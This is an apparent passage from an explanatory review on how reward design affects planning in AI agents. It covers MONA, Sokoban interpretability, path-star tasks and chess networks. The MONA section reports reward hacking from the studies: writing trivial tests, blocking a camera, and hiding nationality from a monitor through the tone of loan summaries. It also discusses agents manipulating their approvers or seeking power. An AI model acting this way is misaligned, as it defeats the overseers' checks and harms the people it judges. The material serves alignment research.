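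Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the optimal value of the next state, for the same reason that one step of look-ahead is enough with a perfect potential. If the approval is instead the value of the next state when an expert takes over, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. The agent picks the best next step assuming the expert will take over afterwards, and doing this at every step can only help, so MONA can do better than imitation.

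They also prove that MONA limits what an agent has an incentive to control. By their definition, an agent has an incentive to control anything that lies on a causal path from its action to a reward that counts towards that action. In ordinary training, this includes every later state and reward. With MONA, it includes only the action's immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval.

### Three tests against ordinary training

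In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores.

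After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more reward in training, but the MONA agent did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both results held across ten runs of each method. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave it room to improve, and they think this instruction subtly affected learning.

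In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant on the basis of the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one -1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

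$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

MONA agents reached roughly this score. Ordinary agents exceeded it while hardly ever triggering the monitor, because they had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply, but the MONA agents' did not.

The overseer's foresight contributed little to this result. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the outcome was much the same. MONA worked here mainly because the reward for the final decision no longer affected how the model wrote the summary.

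The third test, a small grid world, did involve foresight. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The designers wanted one box in the hole. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in. MONA's agent pushed in one box and stopped. A version with a neural network gave the same result, and training with MONA also removed the camera-blocking from a network that initially did it every time.

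The researchers produced the approval for the grid by computing the best policy for the behaviour they wanted and then using its values. They had to solve the task first, as the designer of a perfect potential must.

Farquhar and colleagues also report an inconclusive experiment that complicates the contrast. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. Under ordinary training, they tried this and their rewards rose, but they always went back to the competitive bidding that MONA produced. The researchers suspect a problem with their training set-up, but the agents still didn't settle on a long plan that training rewarded.

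### What the overseer fails to foresee

The researchers added varying amounts of random noise to the overseer's approval in the grid world. More noise made the agent less likely to push in a box at all. Lengthening the training horizon to several steps restored its performance but made it more likely to block the camera. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, though it blocked the camera less often than an agent with very noisy approval. In this experiment, the agent needed foresight from either the overseer or a longer training horizon, and only the overseer's foresight ruled out camera-blocking.

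On harder tasks, an agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They intend the method for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, and don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks developers could usually detect and correct.

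An obvious way to improve the overseer's foresight is to show it what happens next, and the researchers tried this with the loan applications. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the researchers used the result as approval for the summary. The reward hack soon returned, because the agent learned to influence the fixed copy's decision by conveying nationality through the tone of the summary.

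Consulting better forecasters can cause a similar problem. Suppose the overseer sets up a prediction market on how much reward each summary will lead to. Traders who notice the hidden signal will correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer will approve the summary without knowing why it works. The safest approach is for the overseer to ask only whether a step would help if they had to finish the task themselves, but this also rules out more good strategies than any other approach.

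### Who has to predict the future

As Farquhar and colleagues note, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training in 2020, partly because a trained model may learn to optimise for itself regardless of the horizon used in training. Critics also object that the method gives the overseer the hardest part of the job. When an agent sends an email in ordinary training, the overseer can wait to reward it until a good reply arrives, but in myopic training the overseer has to judge the email straight away. Waiting for the reply would make judging easier, but it would also reward the agent for influencing what the overseer later sees, as in the loan experiment.

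Another objection is that approval and reward are interchangeable. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in state $s$, and define a reward

$$R(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} M(s',a')\right].$$

An agent that maximises its total $R$ over the whole task will choose the same actions as one that maximises $M$ at each step. So if the approval is perfect, some ordinary reward is just as safe.

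Defenders accept the mathematics but reply that real overseers make mistakes, and that a small mistake in a reward can do more harm than a small mistake in approval. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person approving individual actions would not have approved another circle. Critics answer that a person assigning rewards wouldn't have rewarded one either. They add that an overseer who approves whatever seems likely to gather the most berries will teach the agent to acquire power to get them, at least to the extent that the overseer can see that power helps.

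Much of this disagreement depends on whether the overseer is more capable than the agent. An overseer with AI assistance might recognise a good step without working out all its consequences, and could stop an agent that began to gather power. If the agent is more capable, even some defenders of myopic training expect little advantage from it.

### Whether agents would outcompete tools

The competitive objection to the whole approach, which Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is that AI systems that act for themselves will displace tools that only advise people. One reason is that people slow decisions down. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, making the rest instantaneous only doubles the speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments that allowed players to use computers, human judgement was valuable at first, but from about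 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. A system that is good at choosing actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. A tool that leaves those choices to people will learn less efficiently.

Drexler replies that the argument from speed applies far more to tactics than to strategy. A government can spend years preparing a plan that calls for responses within minutes. Drexler's services also don't have to wait for a person at every step. RAND, a research organisation, has modelled the economics of a Tool World, where AI only assists people, and an Agent World, where AI works autonomously at least as well as people do and can copy itself. Drexler's proposal falls between the two, because a service can act on its own within a bounded task.

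The argument from speed applies less to MONA, because it needs the overseer only during training. A team could spend days judging one action, and the trained agent could then act at full speed without them. The remaining disadvantage is the loss of strategies like Move 37, and how much this matters depends on how well the developer can measure success. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so an unexpected strategy that wins is better. In the loan test, the ordinary agent's extra reward came entirely from the discrimination the designers wanted to prevent. But a company that saw only the scores would prefer that agent, which is the strongest reason to doubt that competing companies would keep using short-horizon training.

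### No reward for long plans, or no long plans

A system that earns no reward for long plans may still be able to plan, and it may be doing so to win approval.

An agent trained with MONA still earns approval for those steps of a long plan that the overseer likes. It earns nothing for later benefits the overseer didn't foresee, as long as approval doesn't depend on results. If developers then choose among trained agents by how well they complete long tasks, results affect the selection again. An agent may also find a long reward hack by chance because the first step looks good by itself. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns -91, so a shorter horizon doesn't always mean a lower total reward.

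Defenders and critics of myopic training agree that it needn't produce short-sighted thinking. Language models learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. Training on an overseer's approval may even push an agent to look ahead. If the overseer judges actions by their likely consequences, an agent that can predict those consequences will often know what the overseer will approve in a new situation, although a good rule of thumb may work just as well. A single step also leaves a lot of room for written search. In MONA, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, and in the programming test the model could write up to 4,096 tokens in each step.

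The incentive theorem explicitly allows for planning to win approval. Because approval counts towards the agent's reward, the agent has an incentive to influence whoever gives it, for instance by making a weak action sound promising. To do this well, it may have to predict how the overseer will react to different explanations, a form of look-ahead that is rewarded within one step. Drexler sees a similar danger in AI advisers that compete for customers, since the most appealing advice is often not the best. Drexler proposes training an adviser on how well its advice would work if the client took it, rather than on whether the client takes it.

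A system might also choose steps that the overseer likes in order to gain influence after training. Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, even if the episodes are short. This concern applies to MONA, which uses short episodes to teach behaviour that serves a distant end. The reward would do nothing to remove such a goal if a system without it would have chosen the same steps.

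## Planning learned under a shaped reward: the Sokoban agents

Habit and search can produce the same moves, so researchers have examined the insides of trained networks to tell which one they use, most thoroughly in agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban. These agents received rewards for intermediate progress as well as for finishing, and they still learned to plan.

### The puzzle and its reward

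In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8 by 8 squares. A program generated 900,000 of them for training, and the tests use new ones.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) gave their agents a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target. The agents lost 1 for each box they pushed off a target and 0.01 for every step, and an attempt lasted at most 120 steps. The discount factor was 0.97, which gives a horizon of about 33 steps by the usual rule of thumb. With this discount, finishing a level 75 steps from now is worth about as much as placing a single box immediately.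 Guez and colleagues chose this factor because it made training steadier, although it slightly lowered the best scores.

The box rewards are close to potential-based shaping, with the number of boxes on targets as the potential. They lack that method's guarantee, partly because the agent keeps its shaping reward when an attempt ends, as the coding agent did in the earlier example.

The shaping rewards are also sparse. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median training level takes 30 steps to solve. A solution that never takes a box off its target earns four box rewards, so most steps bring only the per-step penalty.

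### A push that pays too early

The box reward can point the wrong way, much as the straight-line potential did in the earlier grid example. Here is an invented board with two boxes, where # is a wall, A the agent, B a box, T a target and a dot an empty square:

```
#######
#..####
#..####
#ABTBT#
#..####
#######
```

If the agent pushes right, the near box lands on a target and the agent gets a reward of 1, but the box also blocks the corridor. The agent can't get past the box or push both boxes at once, so the far box never reaches its target.

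The shortest solution takes 15 moves. The agent walks below the near box, pushes it up out of the way, enters the corridor and pushes the far box onto its target on the fifth move. It then walks back, goes above the near box, pushes it back down and pushes it to the right, onto the remaining target.

With the rewards and discount above, the early push earns a total of about 0.7 over 120 steps, and the full solution about 7.9. But an agent that added up rewards over fewer than 15 moves would choose the early push, because both place one box in that time and the early push does it sooner. An agent could still avoid this trap by habit, if it had learned never to block a corridor that contains an unplaced box. Varied levels make such habits harder to learn, since whether a push is safe may depend on walls and boxes far away.

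### Time to think

The network that Guez and colleagues trained stores a set of numbers for each square of the board and repeatedly updates them, mostly from the numbers at neighbouring squares. It contains no planner and no model of the game. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It carries its numbers over from one move to the next, so it can continue a calculation while it acts.

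After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99 per cent of new levels. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for a few steps at the start, it solved about 5 per cent more of a set of harder levels. A simpler recurrent network trained on the same reward gained nothing from the extra time. So whether training produces planning-like behaviour depends on the network as well as the reward.

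*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* studied an agent of the same design, with the same rewards and discount. The researchers built 200 levels with the same trap as the invented board. Each had a box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. The agent solved none of the levels when it had to act immediately, but solved most when it first stood still for a few steps.

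In a similar set of levels, the agent solved at least half of those with a two-square corridor without extra time, but needed three extra steps to do as well with a 14-square corridor. We would expect this from a search that works back from the far end, but it isn't conclusive. Information takes time to spread across this kind of network, so an agent following a rule of thumb could also need more steps for a longer corridor.

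Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary levels. On levels that their agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without them, it placed its first box about four steps earlier when it failed. This fits the idea that the box reward leads the agent to push boxes too soon, and that planning counteracts this.

The agent also takes extra time to plan. Early in a level it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward (Taufeeque and colleagues give the penalty as 0.1, ten times the figure in the other two papers). During these circles, the plan inside the network grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at matched moments elsewhere. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the agent with the option of standing still for a smaller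 penalty, it did so for many of the steps it would have spent circling. Training had apparently taught the agent to accept a penalty in exchange for time to plan, which is unusually direct evidence that looking ahead gained it more reward than it lost.

### Reading and rewriting the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning* uses probes to find the agent's plan. A probe is a very simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all.

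The probes were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Probes that read a three-by-three patch of the middle layer scored about 0.93 for each direction of push, against about 0.41 for probes that read the same patch of the board. For the agent's own steps, the scores were about 0.86 and 0.34. A probe that read a single square of the network did nearly as well for pushes.

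Combined over the whole board, the predictions form paths that link boxes to targets. When the agent stood still for five steps, these paths predicted what it later did more accurately. The researchers also tested whether the network stores its next moves as an ordered list and found little sign that it does. It seems to hold something more like a map marked with arrows.

Some of the paths changed in ways that suggest the network was checking them. In one level, it first planned to push a box through a corridor that the box would have blocked, then switched to a longer route. When the researchers added a wall in the middle of a level, the network replanned around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes didn't use it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the checking works.

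A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore changed the plan and watched what the agent did. They built levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. The agent normally took the short one. They then added the probes' patterns to the activations to mark squares on the short route as never used and the start of the long route as the way to go. As a control, they added patterns of similar size from untrained probes. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route.

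| Layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random control | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained patterns worked better than the random controls in every layer. The controls' results varied widely between random probes, so the modest gap for boxes in layer 1 is weaker evidence than the rest. Each set of 200 levels came from only 25 designs, rotated and reflected. Still, the agent usually followed the new route to the end of the level, which is hard to explain if the arrows only describe behaviour that something else controls.

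The researchers also used this method to help the agent. In the corridor levels, they wrote into the network a plan to step into the corridor or push the nearby box aside. When the intervention had the right strength and was made at the right layer, the agent could solve levels it would otherwise have failed, without any thinking time.

### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a 2025 follow-up to the work of Taufeeque and colleagues, partly explained the mechanism. The network keeps 96 numbers for each square, and 59 of them represent movements of a box or the agent. One, for example, is high on squares from which a box will move right. Erasing the earlier values of all 59 lowered the network's success rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing those of the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing those of 37 chosen at random from the 59 lowered it by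 41.3 per cent.

The network starts short paths at the boxes and the targets. Its learned weights extend each path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They extend paths more strongly straight ahead than round corners, so paths turn mainly when they can't continue straight. If a path reaches an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few squares, which lets another route grow. Where paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other trained networks. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

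Whether this counts as search depends on how much evaluation search must involve. Taufeeque and colleagues use the term only for a system that generates several plans, predicts how well each would turn out and picks the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that their agent doesn't do this. They could not find a value attached to each plan, and the levels where the agent needed more thinking time were not the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to do more work.

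The later account is compatible with a simpler kind of search, in which the network considers possible routes, predicts where pushes will lead, and rejects routes that fail. This meets the definition of search used here, though the network seems to evaluate mostly whether a route is possible rather than how good it is.

### Other networks and another game

The appendices to *Interpreting Emergent Planning* repeat some of the tests on a network that has no memory between moves and passes each board through 24 blocks of layers. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's steps up to about the sixteenth, so the network may plan the pushes first and then the steps. Changing the plan redirected this agent too, most reliably in the first block. Recurrence therefore doesn't seem necessary for learning to plan in Sokoban, although the researchers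 call this evidence preliminary.

They also trained the recurrent design on Mini PacMan, a maze game in which ghosts chase the agent. Food initially covers the maze and each piece earns a reward of 1, so the agent is rewarded far more often than in Sokoban. The probe for the agent's steps over the rest of the attempt found little. Probes limited to the next 16 steps did better, and the paths they showed often led to a power pill or a ghost that the agent could eat.

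Denser rewards may explain the shorter plans, but so may the ghosts, which make the distant future harder to predict. The researchers describe these results as very preliminary, and they did not test whether changing the paths would change what the agent did.

### What the shaped reward contributed

These results rule out a strong version of the claim that shaping removes the pressure to plan. They are much weaker evidence about dense guidance, because the Sokoban reward gives no guidance on most steps and is sometimes misleading. An agent that simply followed it would fail many levels, so looking ahead could still gain much more reward. The misleading rewards explain why shaping did not remove the pressure to plan, but they may not have created it, because an agent rewarded only for finishing would still lose the level by sealing the corridor.

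The timing doesn't show whether the box reward helped the agent learn to plan either. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* examined the agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. The probes became more accurate during the same period that the agent began to benefit from thinking time. We would expect this if the plans produced the benefit, but many skills improve early in training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions. The agent learned to plan long before training ended. The box reward might have sped this up by teaching the agent to move boxes, or delayed it by making greedy pushes attractive at first.

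Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared in the first 70 million training steps. After that, the benefit grew slightly and plateaued on hard levels, but slowly declined on medium ones. They suggest that the agent got better at judging when to think. It may also have come to rely more on habit in the easier levels, but a change in the benefit from extra time can't distinguish the two explanations.

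Easier levels may also have helped the agents learn. Guez and colleagues found that agents trained on only 1,000 levels did worse, even on those levels, than agents trained on far more. They think a large set provides a natural curriculum because it includes levels that a beginner can solve. Planning may therefore have depended on the box rewards, the easier levels or both.

*Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) did vary the reward, but measured only performance. It compared nine training signals on nine kinds of planning problem, using the same network design and PPO set-up throughout. Agents given a reward at the end solved 40.4 per cent of problems on average. Those rewarded for each change in the number of goals achieved, as in the Sokoban box reward, solved 39.5 per cent, and those trained with potential-based shaping solved 41.6 per cent.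 Some of the other signals did much worse.

The end reward in this comparison counted how many goals the final state met, so it was finely graded. The small differences therefore fit Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that delay matters little when the final score is graded, but they don't show how an all-or-nothing reward would compare. In Sokoban, every design solved only 4.4 to 5.1 per cent of levels, so there was little skill to explain.

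None of these studies trained matched Sokoban agents on different rewards and then examined their networks, so we can't tell from them whether shaping weakened planning, sped it up or made it possible. Guez and colleagues trained the same design to cross a grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty for hitting an obstacle and a small penalty for each step. It succeeded 99 per cent of the time, but they did not inspect the network, and finding a path across a grid is much easier than solving Sokoban.

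The missing experiment would keep the network, levels and amount of training the same and change only the reward. One group of agents would earn reward only for finishing a level. A second would get the usual box rewards, and a third would get shaping based on the optimal value of every position, as computed by a solver. Each group would need several runs, and the agents would then be tested with the same probes, interventions and corridor levels. The experiment should compare agents that solve equally many levels as well as agents with equal training, because a weak player will have poor plans whatever its reward.

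If dense guidance removes the pressure to plan, the agents trained with the solver's help should still solve new levels, but form weaker plans and gain less from time to think. If shaping only delays planning, those agents should also develop plans, but later. The agents rewarded only for finishing might never start learning. If so, the researchers could add single-box levels and see whether plans then develop. The agents trained with the solver would be the most informative group, because they would face the test levels without its help.

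## When demonstrations prevent a model from learning to plan, and when they teach it

The Sokoban agents learned to play without seeing any solved levels. Developers of language models more often start with demonstrations, which give the model a correct answer to match at every step, so training doesn't have to wait for a first success. But a demonstration usually shows a planner's actions without the planning behind them. A model can match some demonstrations by copying but can hardly match others without looking ahead.

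### A task with one hard choice

Language models usually imitate through teacher forcing. Training asks for each next token while showing the model the correct preceding ones, whatever the model would have written itself. For a prompt $p$ with the correct answer $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$, training adjusts the model to increase

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the path-star task to show how this can go wrong. As in the curriculum experiments, the model has to write out the one branch, or arm, of a star that leads from the start node to a given target. All the arms are equally long, and the prompt lists their arrows in random order. Here is an invented example with the target 14:

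```
       7 →  3 → 20 →  5
     /
12  —  9 → 16 →  1 → 14   (target)
     \
       2 → 11 →  8 →  6
```

The correct answer is 12, 9, 16, 1, 14. The table shows what teacher forcing puts in front of the model at each step.

| Correct nodes in view | Node to predict | Easiest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | Trace back from 14 to 1, 16 and 9 |
| 12, 9 | 16 | Copy it from the arrow 9 → 16 |
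| 12, 9, 16 | 1 | Copy it from the arrow 16 → 1 |
| 12, 9, 16, 1 | 14 | Copy it from the arrow 1 → 14 |

Only the first choice requires look-ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned to copy, it learns nothing more from the last three nodes, and only the first node still provides a training signal for tracing an arm.

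Learning to plan from the first node alone is hard, because the model gets that node right only if every step of the trace is right. Suppose the model could carry out any of 10 simple operations at each step, and only one of them is "find the node before this one". A trace of 3 steps then has 1,000 possible combinations of operations, and a trace of 10 steps has 10 billion. Under certain assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning from the first node alone takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps. So even when a demonstration seems to guide every step, the training signal for the one decision that needs planning can be much like a sparse reward.

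### Results no better than chance

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and a recurrent network called Mamba, each on up to 200,000 stars with randomly numbered nodes. The networks fitted their training examples perfectly, but on new stars of the same shape with $d$ arms, they found the right arm only about $1/d$ of the time, the same as random guessing. Some runs went through the data 500 times, so too little training doesn't explain the failure.

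The researchers checked for copying by placing each network at the start of a random arm. The network almost always followed that arm to the tip, whether or not the target was there.

Two changes to the training helped. In one, called teacherless training, blanks replaced the correct preceding nodes, so the network had to work out the whole arm from the prompt. The networks often couldn't fit even their training data this way, but they succeeded on some of the easier stars, where they learned the nodes near the target first and worked backwards. In the other, the training data gave the arm in reverse, from the target to the start. Even the networks trained from scratch could then learn the task, because only one arrow points to each node. Reversal removes the need for look-ahead, so its success shows only that the networks could learn to trace an arm, not that they had learned to plan.

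Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, dropped the copied nodes from the training target and trained transformers to predict only the first node. None of the 11 runs learned the task with two, three, four or five arms, so copying isn't the whole problem. The later nodes could have taught the network to trace an arm, but teacher forcing makes tracing unnecessary.

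### Hiding part of the answer

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several small changes that let ordinary transformers learn the task. One is to hide some of the correct nodes during training or replace them with random ones. Suppose that in the example above, 9 and 16 are hidden and the model must predict 1. It can't copy 1 from the arrow that leads to it, but it can find 1 by going one step back from the target. If only 9 is hidden and the model must predict 16, the answer is two steps back. The first node, 9, is three steps back. A single demonstration therefore contains an easy, a medium and a hard version of the same problem, much like the curricula that made sparse rewards learnable.

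The other successful changes also give the model easier versions of the problem. The target can be a random node on the arm instead of always the tip, or the training data can mix arms of different lengths. The arms can also branch again further out, so the model practises the same kind of choice several times. Mixing lengths does nothing to stop the model from copying, so preventing copying isn't essential.

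Some much denser targets also worked. In one method, the model had to score all the nodes at each step, ranking the remaining nodes on the correct arm in order and above every node on the other arms. With five arms like those in the example, each demonstration provides about 400 comparisons between nodes on the correct arm and nodes elsewhere. This method worked better than giving the model the future nodes as an unordered set.

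Other dense targets helped little. When the graph branched so that several next nodes were equally acceptable, the model mostly failed. Frydenlund suspects this target rewards the model for spreading its guesses evenly, which is what a failing model does at the start node. In another test, the model first wrote a list that paired each arm's first node with its tip. It learned to identify the first nodes and the tips, but not how to pair them. It solved the task in only 4 of 80 runs.

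The amount of supervision therefore predicts very little here. Training on every node fails, as does training on only one, and training on hundreds of comparisons can succeed or fail depending on what the model must do to answer them. The successful methods all include targets that the model can reach only by doing part of the trace, because nothing it can see lets it skip that part. This supports the idea that what supervision reveals matters more than how much there is, but hiding the answer isn't enough unless the model also gets problems it can already nearly solve.

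### How far the failure reaches

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that teacher forcing would cause similar problems in harder tasks. For example, a novelist may have to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve, but a model that has already read both can learn to write the resolution by simple deduction. They did not test this directly. Frydenlund considers the wider conclusion unfounded, or at least extremely limited, because minor changes make the original task learnable.

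Frydenlund's own results support a more modest conclusion, that part of the original failure came from choices that have nothing to do with planning. Every method still stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous. The 2025 experiments also made learning easier by generating fresh graphs throughout training and putting the question before the list of arrows. Under the original conditions, naming a random node as the target worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

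Frydenlund also argues that the hard part is piecing an arm together from shuffled arrows, rather than planning. This is partly right, since tracing the only route back from the target takes no search. But the model still has to work out a later step before an earlier one, which it can't do if it has only learned to work forward.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on binary trees. The path divides at every intermediate node, so, unlike in a star, the previous node doesn't reveal the next, and every prediction needs some look-ahead. Ordinary next-token training stayed at 50 per cent on two-armed stars however much data it used, but on the trees it began to work and improved with more data and larger models. Most natural text probably resembles the trees more than the stars, since writers make many choices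 as they go along, so the tree results give a better idea of what ordinary demonstrations might teach.

### Predicting more than one token

Huang, Zhou and colleagues were mainly interested in training a model to predict several future tokens at once. With $k$ output heads, where head $j$ predicts the token $j$ places ahead, the loss for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$-\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_j(x_{t+j} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

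When $k = 1$, this is ordinary teacher forcing. When generating text, the model still writes one token at a time with its first head, so any planning it does for that token is internal.

On stars with two arms of the same length as those in the example, one extra head was enough to reach 100 per cent with half a million training examples. The example shows why one might be enough. After 12, 9 and 16, the extra head has to predict 14, which is already in the prompt. After 12 and 9, it has to predict 1, which is one step back from the target, and after 12 alone, it has to predict 16, which is two steps back. The first head then needs only one more step to find 9. The extra target therefore provides the same series of progressively harder problems as hiding nodes does.

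Huang, Zhou and colleagues prove that training follows this backward order for a simplified two-layer transformer on a smaller star, with one node between the start and each tip. Because the extra head has to predict the target, the first layer learns to attend to it. The second layer can then learn to find the arrow that leads there. Under next-token training, the signals for the two layers are entangled, and neither layer learns its part.

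The benefit extends to tasks with more alternatives. In 3-SAT, the model has to make each variable true or false so that every clause of a logical formula is true. Accuracy rose from 10.4 per cent with next-token training to 87.5 per cent with seven heads. In Countdown, where the model has to reach a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers, accuracy rose only from 60.3 to 64.9 per cent. Both gains are consistent with better internal search, but higher accuracy alone isn't proof that the model compares candidate solutions.

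*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) also reports a gain on Blocksworld, a classic planning task. With the largest training set, a two-token method with some further changes raised accuracy from 77.9 to 85.7 per cent. But predicting further ahead can make models worse at predicting the next token. In tests on stories, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found a noticeable decline with several methods that use extra token targets.

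Rewriting the demonstrations can also supply the missing look-ahead. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copied nodes from later in the path and inserted them, between markers, just before the first choice. They kept ordinary teacher forcing and mixed the altered examples with the originals. On stars with 20 arms of the length in the example, accuracy rose from 5 to 100 per cent. The trained model reached this accuracy even when it wrote its answer without an insertion, so it had learned to look ahead internally.

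That stopped working on two-armed stars with paths of length 10 instead of 5. The model stayed at 50 per cent when it answered directly, but reached 91 per cent when it first wrote its own subgoal. So the same demonstrations taught the model to look ahead internally on short paths, but only in writing on long ones.

### A limit on planning without writing

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps ahead models can learn to plan internally when training feedback covers only the final result. Each model had to output only the first node on the correct arm of a graph. They trained each copy on arms of a single length, so it couldn't work up from easier cases. They counted a length as learned if the model did detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms.

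A small transformer trained from scratch solved arms with three nodes beyond the start but failed at four. This agrees with earlier reports of total failure, where the shortest arms already had four such nodes, although Xu and colleagues present it as a contradiction. Fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only with examples in the prompt, reached seven.

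Models that did no better than guessing when trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight nodes could often solve those lengths after training on five. So the networks had the capacity to carry out a longer trace but couldn't learn it from an all-or-nothing target. Xu and colleagues contrast this with work by Saparov and colleagues (2025), in which small transformers trained on a mixture of depths learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. When demonstrations included the trace back from the target before the answer, fine-tuned models solved 20-step problems, the longest tried, after only 20 training updates.

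The ceiling applies to one artificial task, in which every step is the same operation and no rule of thumb helps. It also dates from early 2026, and pretraining has improved quickly since. But the gap between 5 internal steps and 20 easily learned written steps is large, which suggests that on long tasks a model will learn to search in writing much more easily than internally.

Some successes that look like internal planning may also involve very little of it. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), the model memorises the edges of one fixed star-shaped graph instead of reading them in the prompt. Given the node at the tip of an arm, it can learn to write the path from the centre, including the hard first node. The paper's explanation is that the network stores related nodes close together, which turns a long chain of steps into a single comparison.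 The model then solves the task well through a learned habit rather than a search.

### Chess networks that imitate a search

Chess programs provide much richer demonstrations, because a strong program can search every position it labels. To train Leela Chess Zero's policy network, a tree search explored many continuations from each position, and the network learned to match the moves the search selected. The label gives the chosen move but omits the line of play that justifies it.

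In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied how a chess network chooses moves without tree search. They used puzzles that a weaker network got wrong, so that obvious patterns would not be enough to solve them. They then replaced the network's activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. Replacing them on the square where the player's second move would land often made the network much worse at choosing the first move than replacing them on other squares did. Some attention heads carried information from the second move's square back to the squares of the first move.

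A simple probe, like those used on the Sokoban agents, could also predict the player's following move with 92 per cent accuracy in positions with a single best line. Together with the replacement tests, this is strong evidence of internal look-ahead, but weaker evidence of search, which involves comparing alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network considers more than one line and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though the extent varies greatly between positions.

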